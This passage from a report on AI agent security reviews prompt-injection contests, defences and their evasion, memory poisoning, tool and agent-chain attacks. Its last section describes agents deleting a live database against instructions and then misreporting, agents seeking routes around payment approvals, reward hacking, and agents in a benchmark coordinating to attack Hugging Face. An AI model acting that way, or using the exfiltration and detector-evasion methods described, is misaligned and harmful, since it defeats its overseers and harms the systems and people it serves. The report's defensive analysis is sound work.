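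CAISI also found that an average success rate can hide the most important differences between tasks. The average across five of the attacker's tasks was 57%. Attempts to make the agent download and run a malicious script often succeeded, and a success would let the attacker do almost anything next. Attempts to steal large amounts of data succeeded less often, but a single success could be disastrous.

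### A public competition

The fullest public data on hijacking come from a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with several AI developers and the UK and US government institutes for AI security. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded, across 41 scenarios.

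The agent used tools such as a mailbox or a shop system in 18 scenarios, worked on program code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks in 8. Each scenario began with a prepared conversation that had one slot for the participant's attack text. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. The participant writes part of a marketing email in the same mailbox and tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

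An attack also counted only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of it, because users mostly see that reply and rarely read the log of the agent's actions. The contest used two kinds of judge. A program compared the agent's actions with the target action, and a language model scored the visible reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, each of which had to score above 7. Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, seven used only the program and two used only the language model. The organisers took the threshold of 7 from earlier contests and did not tune it on this data. Nasr and colleagues warn that model judges can be fooled just like other models, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

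Attackers succeeded against every model at least once. Their success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, excluding four scenarios from an early trial round. They succeeded against Gemini in all 37 remaining scenarios and against Opus in 13.

These rates understate how often agents took the harmful action. Gemini carried out the attacker's action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those its reply also passed the second judge, which gives the published 8.5%. For Opus 4.5 the second figure was about 24%, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts and that its reply usually revealed the attack when it did. Such a reply would be useful to a shop that had just paid out a false refund, but it would not recover the money.

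More capable models were not reliably safer. Attack success rates correlated only weakly with scores on a hard science test, and the correlation could easily have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more for safety than the model's ability.

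The contest also gave strong evidence that attacks transfer between models, as adversarial images do. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same one-way pattern. An attacker can therefore develop attacks on a robust model and expect many of them to work on other models.

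Some attacks needed only minor edits to work almost anywhere. One family of 63 attacks, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A few people created most of these universal attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as real-world frequencies. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew the exact action to aim for, which a real attacker would usually have to find out. The organisers also had the developers' filters switched off. The researchers' description of the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn seems too strong, because the denominator includes every exploratory attempt by people of very mixed ability, and a few skilled participants had an outsized influence on the results. An expert's success rate could be well above the average. The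 contest also excluded attacks that unfold over several turns.

### Later rounds and newer models

Gray Swan has kept the competition going. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a developer whose model parameters anyone can download, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it used attacks from the first-quarter round to compare newer models. With 15 attempts, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5%. The rates for the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 ranged from 20.0% to 43.9%.

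Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had also proposed the original competition. A subtler problem is the choice of attacks. Anthropic cautions that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not comparable because the contestants had attacked that model directly. This implies that the other models faced attacks not written for them, so their scores mostly measure how well old attacks transfer. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% shows that such scores can be a poor guide to how a model handles new attacks.

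Anthropic also ran tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attempts. In 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each, 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 7.03% against Opus 4.8. Both models reasoned at length before acting and had no added filter, so the improvement must come from the model itself. But here too, the attacker had practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it against Opus 5.

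An agent's vulnerability to prompt injection can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time in a test with a graphical interface. The effect of longer reasoning also varies with the setting. It more than halved the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 in the coding test but nearly doubled it in a web browsing test.

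### What repeated attempts add up to

Sending a second email costs an attacker almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 0.5%, the lowest rate in the competition, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. A rate that sounds negligible for one email can therefore be a serious risk when a fraudster can send hundreds.

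Independence is a doubtful assumption, though. Several tests have measured both single and repeated attempts. The Opus 4.5 row uses figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a news report on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks.

| Test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
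| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks from the early 2026 round | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

The formula overestimates every time, and the last row shows why. Shade made 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios, and about 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the average of 0.54% doesn't describe any of them.

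The same thing happens whenever some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose half of all scenarios have a success rate of 1% per attempt and the other half are safe. The average is still 0.5%. After 200 attempts, an attacker has an 87% chance of success in each vulnerable scenario and none in the others, so the attack succeeds in about 43% of all scenarios, compared with the 63% that the formula gives.

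The formula can also underestimate the risk, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing. An attacker who sees the agent's replies will drop what fails and build on what nearly worked, so p rises over successive attempts. In the competition, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, which suggests that the contestants as a group learned only modestly. But successes against some models came much faster once someone found a template that worked. A real shop, however, may notice the failed attempts and block the sender.

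The share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded is probably more useful to the shop's owner than the single-attempt rate or the formula. The owner should expect a patient attacker to succeed if the refund agent resembles the one computer-use scenario where an attack worked, but may be fine if it resembles the other 13.

Even a long run of failed attacks is weaker evidence of security than it seems. Willison (2026), a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, discussed an assistant built on Opus 4.6 that did not reveal its secret in 6,000 attempts by email. No successes in 6,000 independent attempts suggests a true success rate below about 0.05%, but only for attackers like those who took part. Willison points out that the result does not guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail.

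### Warnings, training and detectors

The simplest defence is a warning in the prompt. Reflection's scaffold includes a short policy that the agent should treat tool results as data and ignore any instructions in them. Reflection tested this policy on 11 models with one fixed attack, a message made to look as if it came from the user. The policy cut the attack's success rate from 43.4% to 1.1% on the most vulnerable model, and from 3.1% to 0.3% on Reflection's own model, Beam. It had little effect on how well the agents did their ordinary work.

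Reflection acknowledges that a fixed attack is a very easy test. When Gray Swan ran Shade on Beam, individual injections rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could still find one that worked in most scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The researchers chose an attack to suit each defence and assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all.

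| Defence | Method | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| StruQ | Train the model on examples of injections | 100% of cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | above 90% |
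| PIGuard | Screen text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Run the agent again without the user's request and compare its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The benchmarks and attacks differ from row to row, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences. The contrast with fixed attacks is clearer, since the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks was as low as 1% with the two prompting defences and 2% with MetaSecAlign.

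Training-based defences apply the idea of adversarial training to prompt injection. The developer inserts instructions into the data part of many training examples and trains the model to ignore them and continue the user's task. The model learns to resist injections like those in the examples. Nasr and colleagues' attacks mostly got past these defences by imitating messages from the system's operator. Mądry and colleagues had avoided the equivalent problem for images by searching for a new worst case at every training step. That is much harder for text, because the search is slow and S, the set of changes the attacker can make, has no boundary.

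A detector is a second model that looks for injections in incoming text or suspicious content in the output. It requires no change to the agent's model, but it is a learned classifier and has the same weaknesses as any other. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program the detector's confidence score after each try, and the program found injections that read like ordinary office notes. A detector strict enough to catch these would also block many honest messages. About ten of the shop's 10,000 monthly emails are attempts at fraud. Even if a detector catches all ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest, a clerk will have to read about 110 flagged emails, about 100 of them honest.

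MELON detects prompt injection by running the agent a second time, with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from injected text, because an injected instruction doesn't need the user's request to work. An attacker who knows about this check can write an injection that has no effect when the agent is only summarising.

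Newer detectors look better in their developer's own tests. Anthropic's probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the coding test, they cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded from 13 to 4. For web browsing, Anthropic adds a classifier that can block dangerous actions. In 129 browsing scenarios with ten attempts each, attackers succeeded in 11 when Opus 5 ran alone and in none when both safeguards were on. With Opus 4.8, the safeguards reduced that number from 81 to 1.

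These effects are large, and the results for Opus 4.8 suggest that the safeguards account for much of the protection. Still, the test allowed only ten attempts, compared with 200 in the others. Anthropic says that the two safeguards fail independently because one checks what comes in and the other checks what goes out. But an attacker who can test text against both will look for text that passes both, and Nasr and colleagues found that stacking detectors did not stop their attacks.

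Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, argues that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One reader objected that the paper behind the impossibility claim concerns jailbreaks, and that a future architecture might not put everything into a single token stream. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help anyone who has to use today's models. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

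Willison was impressed by the 6,000 failed emails but still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. Some designers go further and build agents on the assumption that an injection will sometimes succeed.

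## What tools, memory and delegation add to the attack surface

A successful injection changes only the model's output text. If the refund agent's model outputs a call for a €38 refund to a stranger, but the scaffold has no refund tool, the shop loses nothing. Two shops can use the same model and receive the same hostile email, but one loses a few euros and the other loses its customer database because their scaffolds give the model different tools.

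An attack surface is the set of inputs and channels through which an adversary could do harm. A spam filter's attack surface consists mainly of incoming mail and training examples. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger one for agents, which includes tool descriptions, plugins, shared workspaces and messages from other agents. Perplexity, a company that runs agents for millions of users, wrote the paper in reply to CAISI's request for information. Most of the additions resemble flaws that security engineers knew about long before language models existed.

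### Borrowed authority

In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to the directory holding the computer's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output. One user, who had no permission to write to the billing file, gave its name as the destination, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called this the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own permissions for someone else.

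The refund agent is in the same position as the compiler. When a hostile email leads it to request a refund, the payment provider checks the shop's credentials, finds them valid and pays. Every access check works as designed, and the log shows an ordinary refund.

Li and colleagues point out that desktop systems give people broad rights because most users act in good faith, fear the consequences of misconduct and work fairly slowly. Someone who gives an agent the same rights can't rely on any of these safeguards, and the agent may make hundreds of calls before a person checks the log.

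EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from company mail and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found it and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in 2025 and said no customer had been affected.

The attacker emails hidden instructions to an employee, which takes no special rights because anyone can email a company. The employee doesn't have to click on anything for the attack to work. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. The instructions redirect Copilot from answering the question to collecting confidential text, which it can access because it has the employee's permissions.

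The attacker still needs a way to receive the stolen text, and Vassilev and colleagues mention displaying images as one possibility. An assistant's answer can include the web address of an image on the attacker's server, with the stolen text added to the end. The program that displays the answer automatically requests the image, which sends the text to the attacker.

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-leader of OWASP's agent project, describes a variant that needs no image. A user asks the agent to summarize an email thread that contains a hidden instruction to reply with the full conversation and earlier attachments. The agent then emails them out.

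The usual remedy for a confused deputy is to make the program act with the rights of whoever made the request. This would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee who made the request was entitled to read the files. Copilot would have needed to apply the rights of the person who wrote the hidden instructions. That requires tracking which words came from that person and which actions those words caused, which language models do not do reliably.

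Credentials can also end up with the wrong agent. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, a coding assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a service that stores program code. During a handover, the token leaks into the context of a second agent that should have few rights. An attacker who can reach only the second agent then gets it to make a private code collection public.

### Memory that outlives the attack

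A model starts each session with only the text in its prompt. To carry information over, many scaffolds save notes, summaries or extracted facts at the end of a session. When the next session starts, they search the saved entries for any related to the new task and add those to the prompt.

In a memory poisoning attack, an outsider gets a false entry into the agent's memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email claiming that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that acts on the email may leak one invoice. An agent with memory may save the claim as a user preference and leak every invoice from then on, even after the email is deleted.

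Websites have a similar flaw, stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker leaves a script in a comment field and the site serves it to every later visitor. A web developer can look for the script because it stays the same from one visitor to the next. But a memory system may rewrite the attacker's sentence as "the user prefers to forward invoices" and lose the record that it came from a stranger's email.

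*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such attacks work. In the study, the attacker controls a document that the user gives to the assistant, but can't see the memory store or take part in later conversations. The attack succeeds only if the assistant stores the false memory, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it.

The researchers first searched for a reusable piece of text that would make the agent store almost any false memory. One language model proposed candidates, a second explained why they had failed, and the first tried again. Adversarial machine learning also searches for worst-case inputs, but here the wrong output is a memory entry.

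They also worked on retrieval. Many memory systems represent each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieve the entries whose embeddings are most similar to that of the new request. The attacker guesses n requests that the user might make, q₁ to qₙ, and looks for the wording m of the false memory that maximises

(1/n) × [sim(e(m), e(q₁)) + … + sim(e(m), e(qₙ))],

where e gives the embedding and sim measures similarity. A language model rejects rewordings that change the meaning.

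For the storage test, Pulipaka and colleagues made 700 cases by combining false memories with documents from 15 sources, such as news articles, legal filings and program code. The memory was meant to influence conversation in 500 cases and actions in 200. A case counted only if the stored entry had the intended meaning. They then tested 400 of the memories in new sessions without the original document. They tested the actions in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works with local files and messaging services.

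GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 memories about actions, or 7.5%. Once agents retrieved a memory, they took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model.

That last range is easy to misread, because it leaves out the attacks that failed earlier. The overall chance of success is

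P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved).

For a model that stores 7.5% of the memories, the result can't exceed 7.5% × 89%, or about 7%, even if every stored memory is retrieved. For a model that stores nearly all of them, it could approach 89%. Pulipaka and colleagues also combined the stages for assistants with a separate memory manager. The attack then succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of the conversation tests, and in up to 66% of the action tests where the later task was close to the subject of the false memory. To get the false memory retrieved, an attacker has to guess what the user will ask for, which is easy when the system handles a shop's refunds all day and harder when it is a general assistant.

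Earlier success rates deserve some caution. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that one well-known claim of over 95% successful storage came largely from idealised settings. When the memory is almost empty, for instance, the agent is likely to find the attacker's entry. Yang and colleagues addressed this in 31 of their 155 test runs by first filling the memory with an average of 48 earlier sessions and about 500 messages.

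In each run, Yang and colleagues added the attacker's text once, to one tool result, and then let the agent work through its remaining tasks. They compared five memory systems and found that all could be poisoned, but the later damage differed widely. Tuning the text to the memory system raised attack success by roughly 2% to 31%. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) also found that results varied between agent frameworks that used the same model.

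When an agent acts on a false memory, the scaffold may save a record of what the agent did, and that record can restate the attacker's instruction in new words. Yang and colleagues also track this in the runs. They call it propagation and distinguish it from persistence, in which the original entry survives. An engineer who deletes the original may leave behind several records derived from it.

### Compromised tools and connectors

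A tool adds text to the prompt twice, first as a description of what it does and later as a result. Its code also often runs with the agent's privileges. A shop that installs a parcel-tracking connector is trusting the connector's maker with both the text and the code, including every future update.

Suppose someone buys the connector from its original maker and changes the description to say that tracking works only if the agent includes the customer's full order history. The agent has no other information about what the tracking service needs, so it may well send the history. A tool's results can do similar damage. Sotiropoulos describes a GitHub connector that returns a list of repositories and suggested next steps, which the agent then carries out using its owner's credentials.

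Some attacks of this kind don't need to influence the model. Li and colleagues explain that OpenClaw's plugins run inside the assistant's central program and inherit its privileges, so a malicious plugin can directly take anything that program can access. They also cite a flaw in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253, that let an attacker run code on the user's machine after one click, without involving the language model.

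The ordinary counterpart is a software supply chain attack, in which the attacker corrupts a component that the victim already trusts. This happened in July 2025 to Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant that developers install as an extension to their code editor. The attacker used a pull request (a proposed code change) to add data-wiping instructions to the extension, and Amazon shipped them in an official release. Cycode, a security company, says nearly a million developers received the instructions. Amazon said that a syntax error kept them from running and that no customer's systems were changed.

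The dangerous part of the Amazon Q attack was a set of instructions for an AI agent. Security teams have scanners for malicious code, but an instruction to delete files looks much like the legitimate instructions around it. The malicious instructions also arrived inside the product, so a defence based on telling the agent to ignore instructions in tool results would not apply.

A tool that runs code deserves special care because it turns any successful injection into a possible break-in. Sotiropoulos cites an attack on Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent. Instructions on a web page led the agent to download a script and run it inside a container, which is meant to separate a program from the rest of the machine. The script escaped by exploiting mistakes in the container's configuration. Security engineers call this kind of flaw remote code execution, and for decades they have tried to prevent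 it by never running text from untrusted sources, but coding agents run new text as a routine part of their work.

### Messages between agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents. An orchestrator might pass a complaint to one agent that reads mail, another that checks orders and a third that issues refunds. Each sees only part of the job and relies on messages from the others.

If the system doesn't verify who sent a message, an attacker can forge one. In Sotiropoulos's example, the attacker registers a fake agent with a copy of a real agent's description, and the other agents start sending it their instructions. Network engineers call this spoofing, and their standard defense is to have each sender sign its messages cryptographically.

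But a signature only proves which agent sent a message. If a hostile email hijacks the shop's mail-reading agent, that agent can send a properly signed refund request to another agent, even without a refund tool of its own. Li and colleagues call it privilege escalation through agent chains when an agent with few rights gets one with more rights to act for it. This is the confused deputy problem with another agent between the attacker and the deputy.

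Testing each model on its own can miss this. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) examined teams of simulated robots in which one robot was compromised. GPT-5.1 scored a perfect 100 for resisting malicious prompts, but it scored 0.62 for infectiousness and 0.77 for obedience when the malicious content came through the team's internal messages. *MemPoison* (2026) similarly found, in tests of ten agents, that false memories from other agents or from tools did more damage than those from the user.

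A message can also spread like a computer worm if it contains instructions for its recipient to pass it on. Greshake and colleagues described emails that make an assistant send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list. Later, in 2024, researchers demonstrated prompts that copied themselves between connected agents and images that spread a jailbreak in the same way, according to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026).

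Whether such a worm spreads depends on the average number of agents that each infected agent infects. Epidemiologists call this number R, and an outbreak grows while R is above 1. If each contact leads to infection with probability p, R is roughly p times the number of contacts. *Mind Viruses* (2026) uses this to derive the rule of thumb that an instruction tends to spread exponentially if agents interact with more than 1/p others. That means more than ten contacts if p is 10%, and more than 200 if p is 0.5%, the lowest success rate in Gray Swan's public competition. An agent with access to a company address book could exceed 200 contacts, but only if the people listed have agents that read their mail.

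*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured the spread in simulated groups of 30 agents. Each of the 12 runs began with three randomly chosen agents receiving infected material and lasted up to 60 steps. In the early stages, each infected agent infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This average, called R, fell below 1 as the simulation ran out of uninfected agents. The number of infected agents grew steadily rather than explosively, by about one every two steps, because agents could only infect those they met.

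The infection spread very unevenly. Of the infected agents, 53% infected no one, and the most active 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. The three agents that spread the infection most were each the most widely read in their run. This suggests that a company's most widely read agent needs more protection than its own permissions would indicate.

The agents also didn't always copy the attacker's instructions exactly. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.98 for adopting the attacker's goal but only 0.71 for adopting both the goal and the instruction to spread it, because agents often reworded that instruction. Rewording slows a worm down but also makes it harder to find by searching for a fixed phrase. All these numbers come from simulations in which every agent is willing to read what the others share.

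### Errors that spread through a chain

A false statement can do damage even if it contains no instruction to copy it. Suppose a fraudster or a rival kettle maker sends the shop twelve invented complaints that a kettle caught fire. The agent that reads mail reports a dangerous defect. From there, each agent responds sensibly to what the previous one reported. The stock agent withdraws the kettle from sale, the purchasing agent cancels the next delivery, and the mail agent warns 3,000 customers.

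Sotiropoulos gives an example from network defence in which a detection agent mistakes normal traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents treat the alert as reliable and begin to isolate machines and shut down services. The company causes its own outage, whether the false alert came from an attacker or from a model's mistake.

Such cascading failures also occur in power grids and overloaded servers. These failures often happen because a component accepts its neighbour's output without checking it. Li and colleagues describe a version that affects availability. When one agent in a chain fails, the agents after it may stall or keep retrying, and the retries add load to the equipment they all share.

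A long chain of agents catches fewer mistakes when the agents tend to miss the same ones. If five agents each notice a false report half the time, independently, the report gets past all five about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If all five use the same model and receive the same summary, they may all make the same mistake, and the chance is then close to 50%. Agents instructed to accept the report add no protection.

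A person may take the last step in an attack. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, a poisoned memory influences an assistant's check of a supplier payment. The assistant tells a finance clerk that the payment meets all policy requirements, and the clerk approves the fraudulent payment. The clerk was supposed to be a safeguard but saw only the assistant's conclusion.

The cause of a failure can be hard to find because the decision behind it may have passed through several agents, a shared file and two retries. Li and colleagues note that responsibility can't easily be traced to any one component.

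### The OWASP list beside NIST's taxonomy

OWASP's top ten for agents covers all five of these paths. The table matches each entry with the closest attack class in NIST's March 2025 taxonomy. The matches in the right-hand column are this report's own, based on a comparison of the two sets of definitions. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links its risks to 25 frameworks to show which controls address each risk, not to match lists of attacks.

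| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | Closest class in NIST's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Outside text redirects the agent | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) and direct prompting attacks (.018) |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Partial: compromising connected resources (.039), for data leaks after an injection |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent uses rights it should not have for the task | None |
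| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, plugin, model or other component is malicious | Partial: supply chain attacks (.05), with model poisoning (.051) as the only listed subclass |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs unsafe code | None |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | False stored content steers later behaviour | Partial: indirect prompt injection (.015), which includes poisoned document collections |
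| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through several agents | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful on the agent's advice | Partial: misaligned outputs (.027), when an injection causes the bad advice |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent acts harmfully outside its intended role | None for failures without an attacker |

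Some of these judgements are debatable. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) counts injection through stored memory among the threats the taxonomy names directly, which would make ASI06 a full match. Vassilev and colleagues discuss poisoned document collections and self-spreading emails, but their short section on agents mentions memory only as a feature that some agents have. They also name arbitrary code execution as a possible result of hijacking, but don't give it its own class.

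The matches are best where an attacker changes what a model produces, and there are none where the harm depends on who holds which rights, how agents identify each other, or what the scaffold does with the output. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately assign to adversarial machine learning only the attacks that exploit a model's statistical, data-based nature, though they acknowledge that AI systems also inherit the supply chain problems of other software, including those of plugins. The confused deputy problem falls outside this scope because it can occur in software with no statistical model, as it did in Hardy's compiler.

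The OWASP list, in turn, has no entry for membership inference or model extraction, although an attacker could try either on a model inside an agent. An organisation that used only one of the two documents to identify its risks would miss some that the other covers.

The OWASP entries overlap, and they mix ways into a system with the consequences of an attack, so five entries without a matching class do not mean that half the risk lies outside adversarial machine learning. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) assigned 964 OWASP codes to 451 incident records, an average of 2.14 each. Amazon Q, for instance, is Sotiropoulos and colleagues' example of tool misuse, but the instructions reached developers through the supply chain. Their example of goal hijacking, EchoLeak, also depended on Copilot's use of the employee's rights.

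In most incidents, therefore, an organisation can intervene at more than one point. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, likewise observes that choices about memory, tool authorisation and delegation can limit the harm from a vulnerability or increase it.

Rogue agents fit this pattern least well. Sotiropoulos compares them to insider threats, which are employees who abuse their access. The comparison works for an agent that an attacker has taken over, because there is still an intruder to find and shut out. It is less helpful when an agent deletes a production database during an ordinary task, with no outsider involved.

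## Security failures of agents that nobody attacked

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs programs from plain instructions. By his account, he had told the agent to make no further changes. It deleted the application's live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that the data could not be restored, but he got it back.

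The deletion involved no hidden instruction or stolen password. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent said it had panicked. That answer is weak evidence of the cause, because it is a natural way to continue a conversation with an angry customer. The agent's direct access to live data explains more, and Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. The case shows that such failures happen in ordinary use, but a single anecdote can't show how often.

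### How an agent does damage on its own

Specification gaming becomes a security risk when the agent's shortcut involves data or systems that someone meant to protect. For example, if a shop judges its refund agent by the number of open complaints, the agent could mark them all as resolved without handling them, which would corrupt the shop's records.

An agent with a sensible goal may still exceed its authorised scope. To find a missing order number, the refund agent might search the accountant's mailbox, which its credentials happen to open. It may also treat a safeguard as an obstacle to the task. If the payment tool holds a €120 refund until a clerk approves it and no clerk is on duty, the agent may look for another way to pay the customer. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior".

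Training can encourage these failures. In reinforcement learning, a training program runs the model on many tasks, scores the results and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a task is impossible, an honest attempt and giving up both score 0. If the scorer wrongly gives a forbidden shortcut a score of 1 with probability q, and 0 otherwise, the shortcut's expected score is q, so training favours it whenever q is above zero.

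A developer could give a score of s for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. Stopping then scores higher on average than the shortcut if s is greater than q. But if neither the model nor the scorer can distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones, s must also be less than p, the chance of solving a hard task honestly, or the model will learn to give up too early. With q = 0.05 and p = 0.3, any s between those values meets both conditions. No value of s does if cheating works more often than honest effort.

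### A threat model with no one in it

Biggio and Roli's threat model starts with the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, but Lemkin's case had no attacker. Mądry and colleagues' formula doesn't cover the case either. It searches for the change δ to the input that does the most damage, but here δ is zero and the harm comes from the original input. A model could resist every permitted change to its input and still delete the database. The attack success rate is also undefined in this case, because there were no attempted attacks.

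One could treat the agent itself as the attacker, as in Sotiropoulos's comparison with insider threats. This helps in assessing the attacker's capability, because the agent's permissions limit the damage it can do, at least as long as it can't acquire more permissions. It works less well for the attacker's goals, because an agent may do harm while pursuing exactly the task its owner assigned.

NIST's taxonomy leaves out non-adversarial flaws, so an organisation that used only the taxonomy to identify its risks would miss this risk. CAISI's request for information lists the risks from uncompromised models as a separate class, alongside those from hostile inputs and poisoned models.

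### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The largest known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They used credentials left exposed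 online, and then previously unknown flaws, to run code on Hugging Face's servers. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents obtained some private data before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found the activity on 19 July after a security alert. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet as early as late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how much this mattered.

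Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed with each other, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

The agents' plan also rested on a mistake about how OpenAI scored them. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But the benchmark's published paper describes a further check that the agent used the intended flaw, and the agents wrongly assumed in their messages that OpenAI ran this check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions, but agrees that many carried on for days after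 they had the flag, for no gain in score. A security analyst listing what an attacker might want from Hugging Face would be unlikely to include clues about a benchmark's scorer.

The agents' transcripts are hard to reconcile with early accounts suggesting that the agents had not understood what they were doing. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were just completing a task, and quoted a Hugging Face employee's impression that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the transcripts include the agents' chains of thought, the text a model produces while working out its next step, and in one of these an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" before justifying it. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board joined the attack during its main phase.

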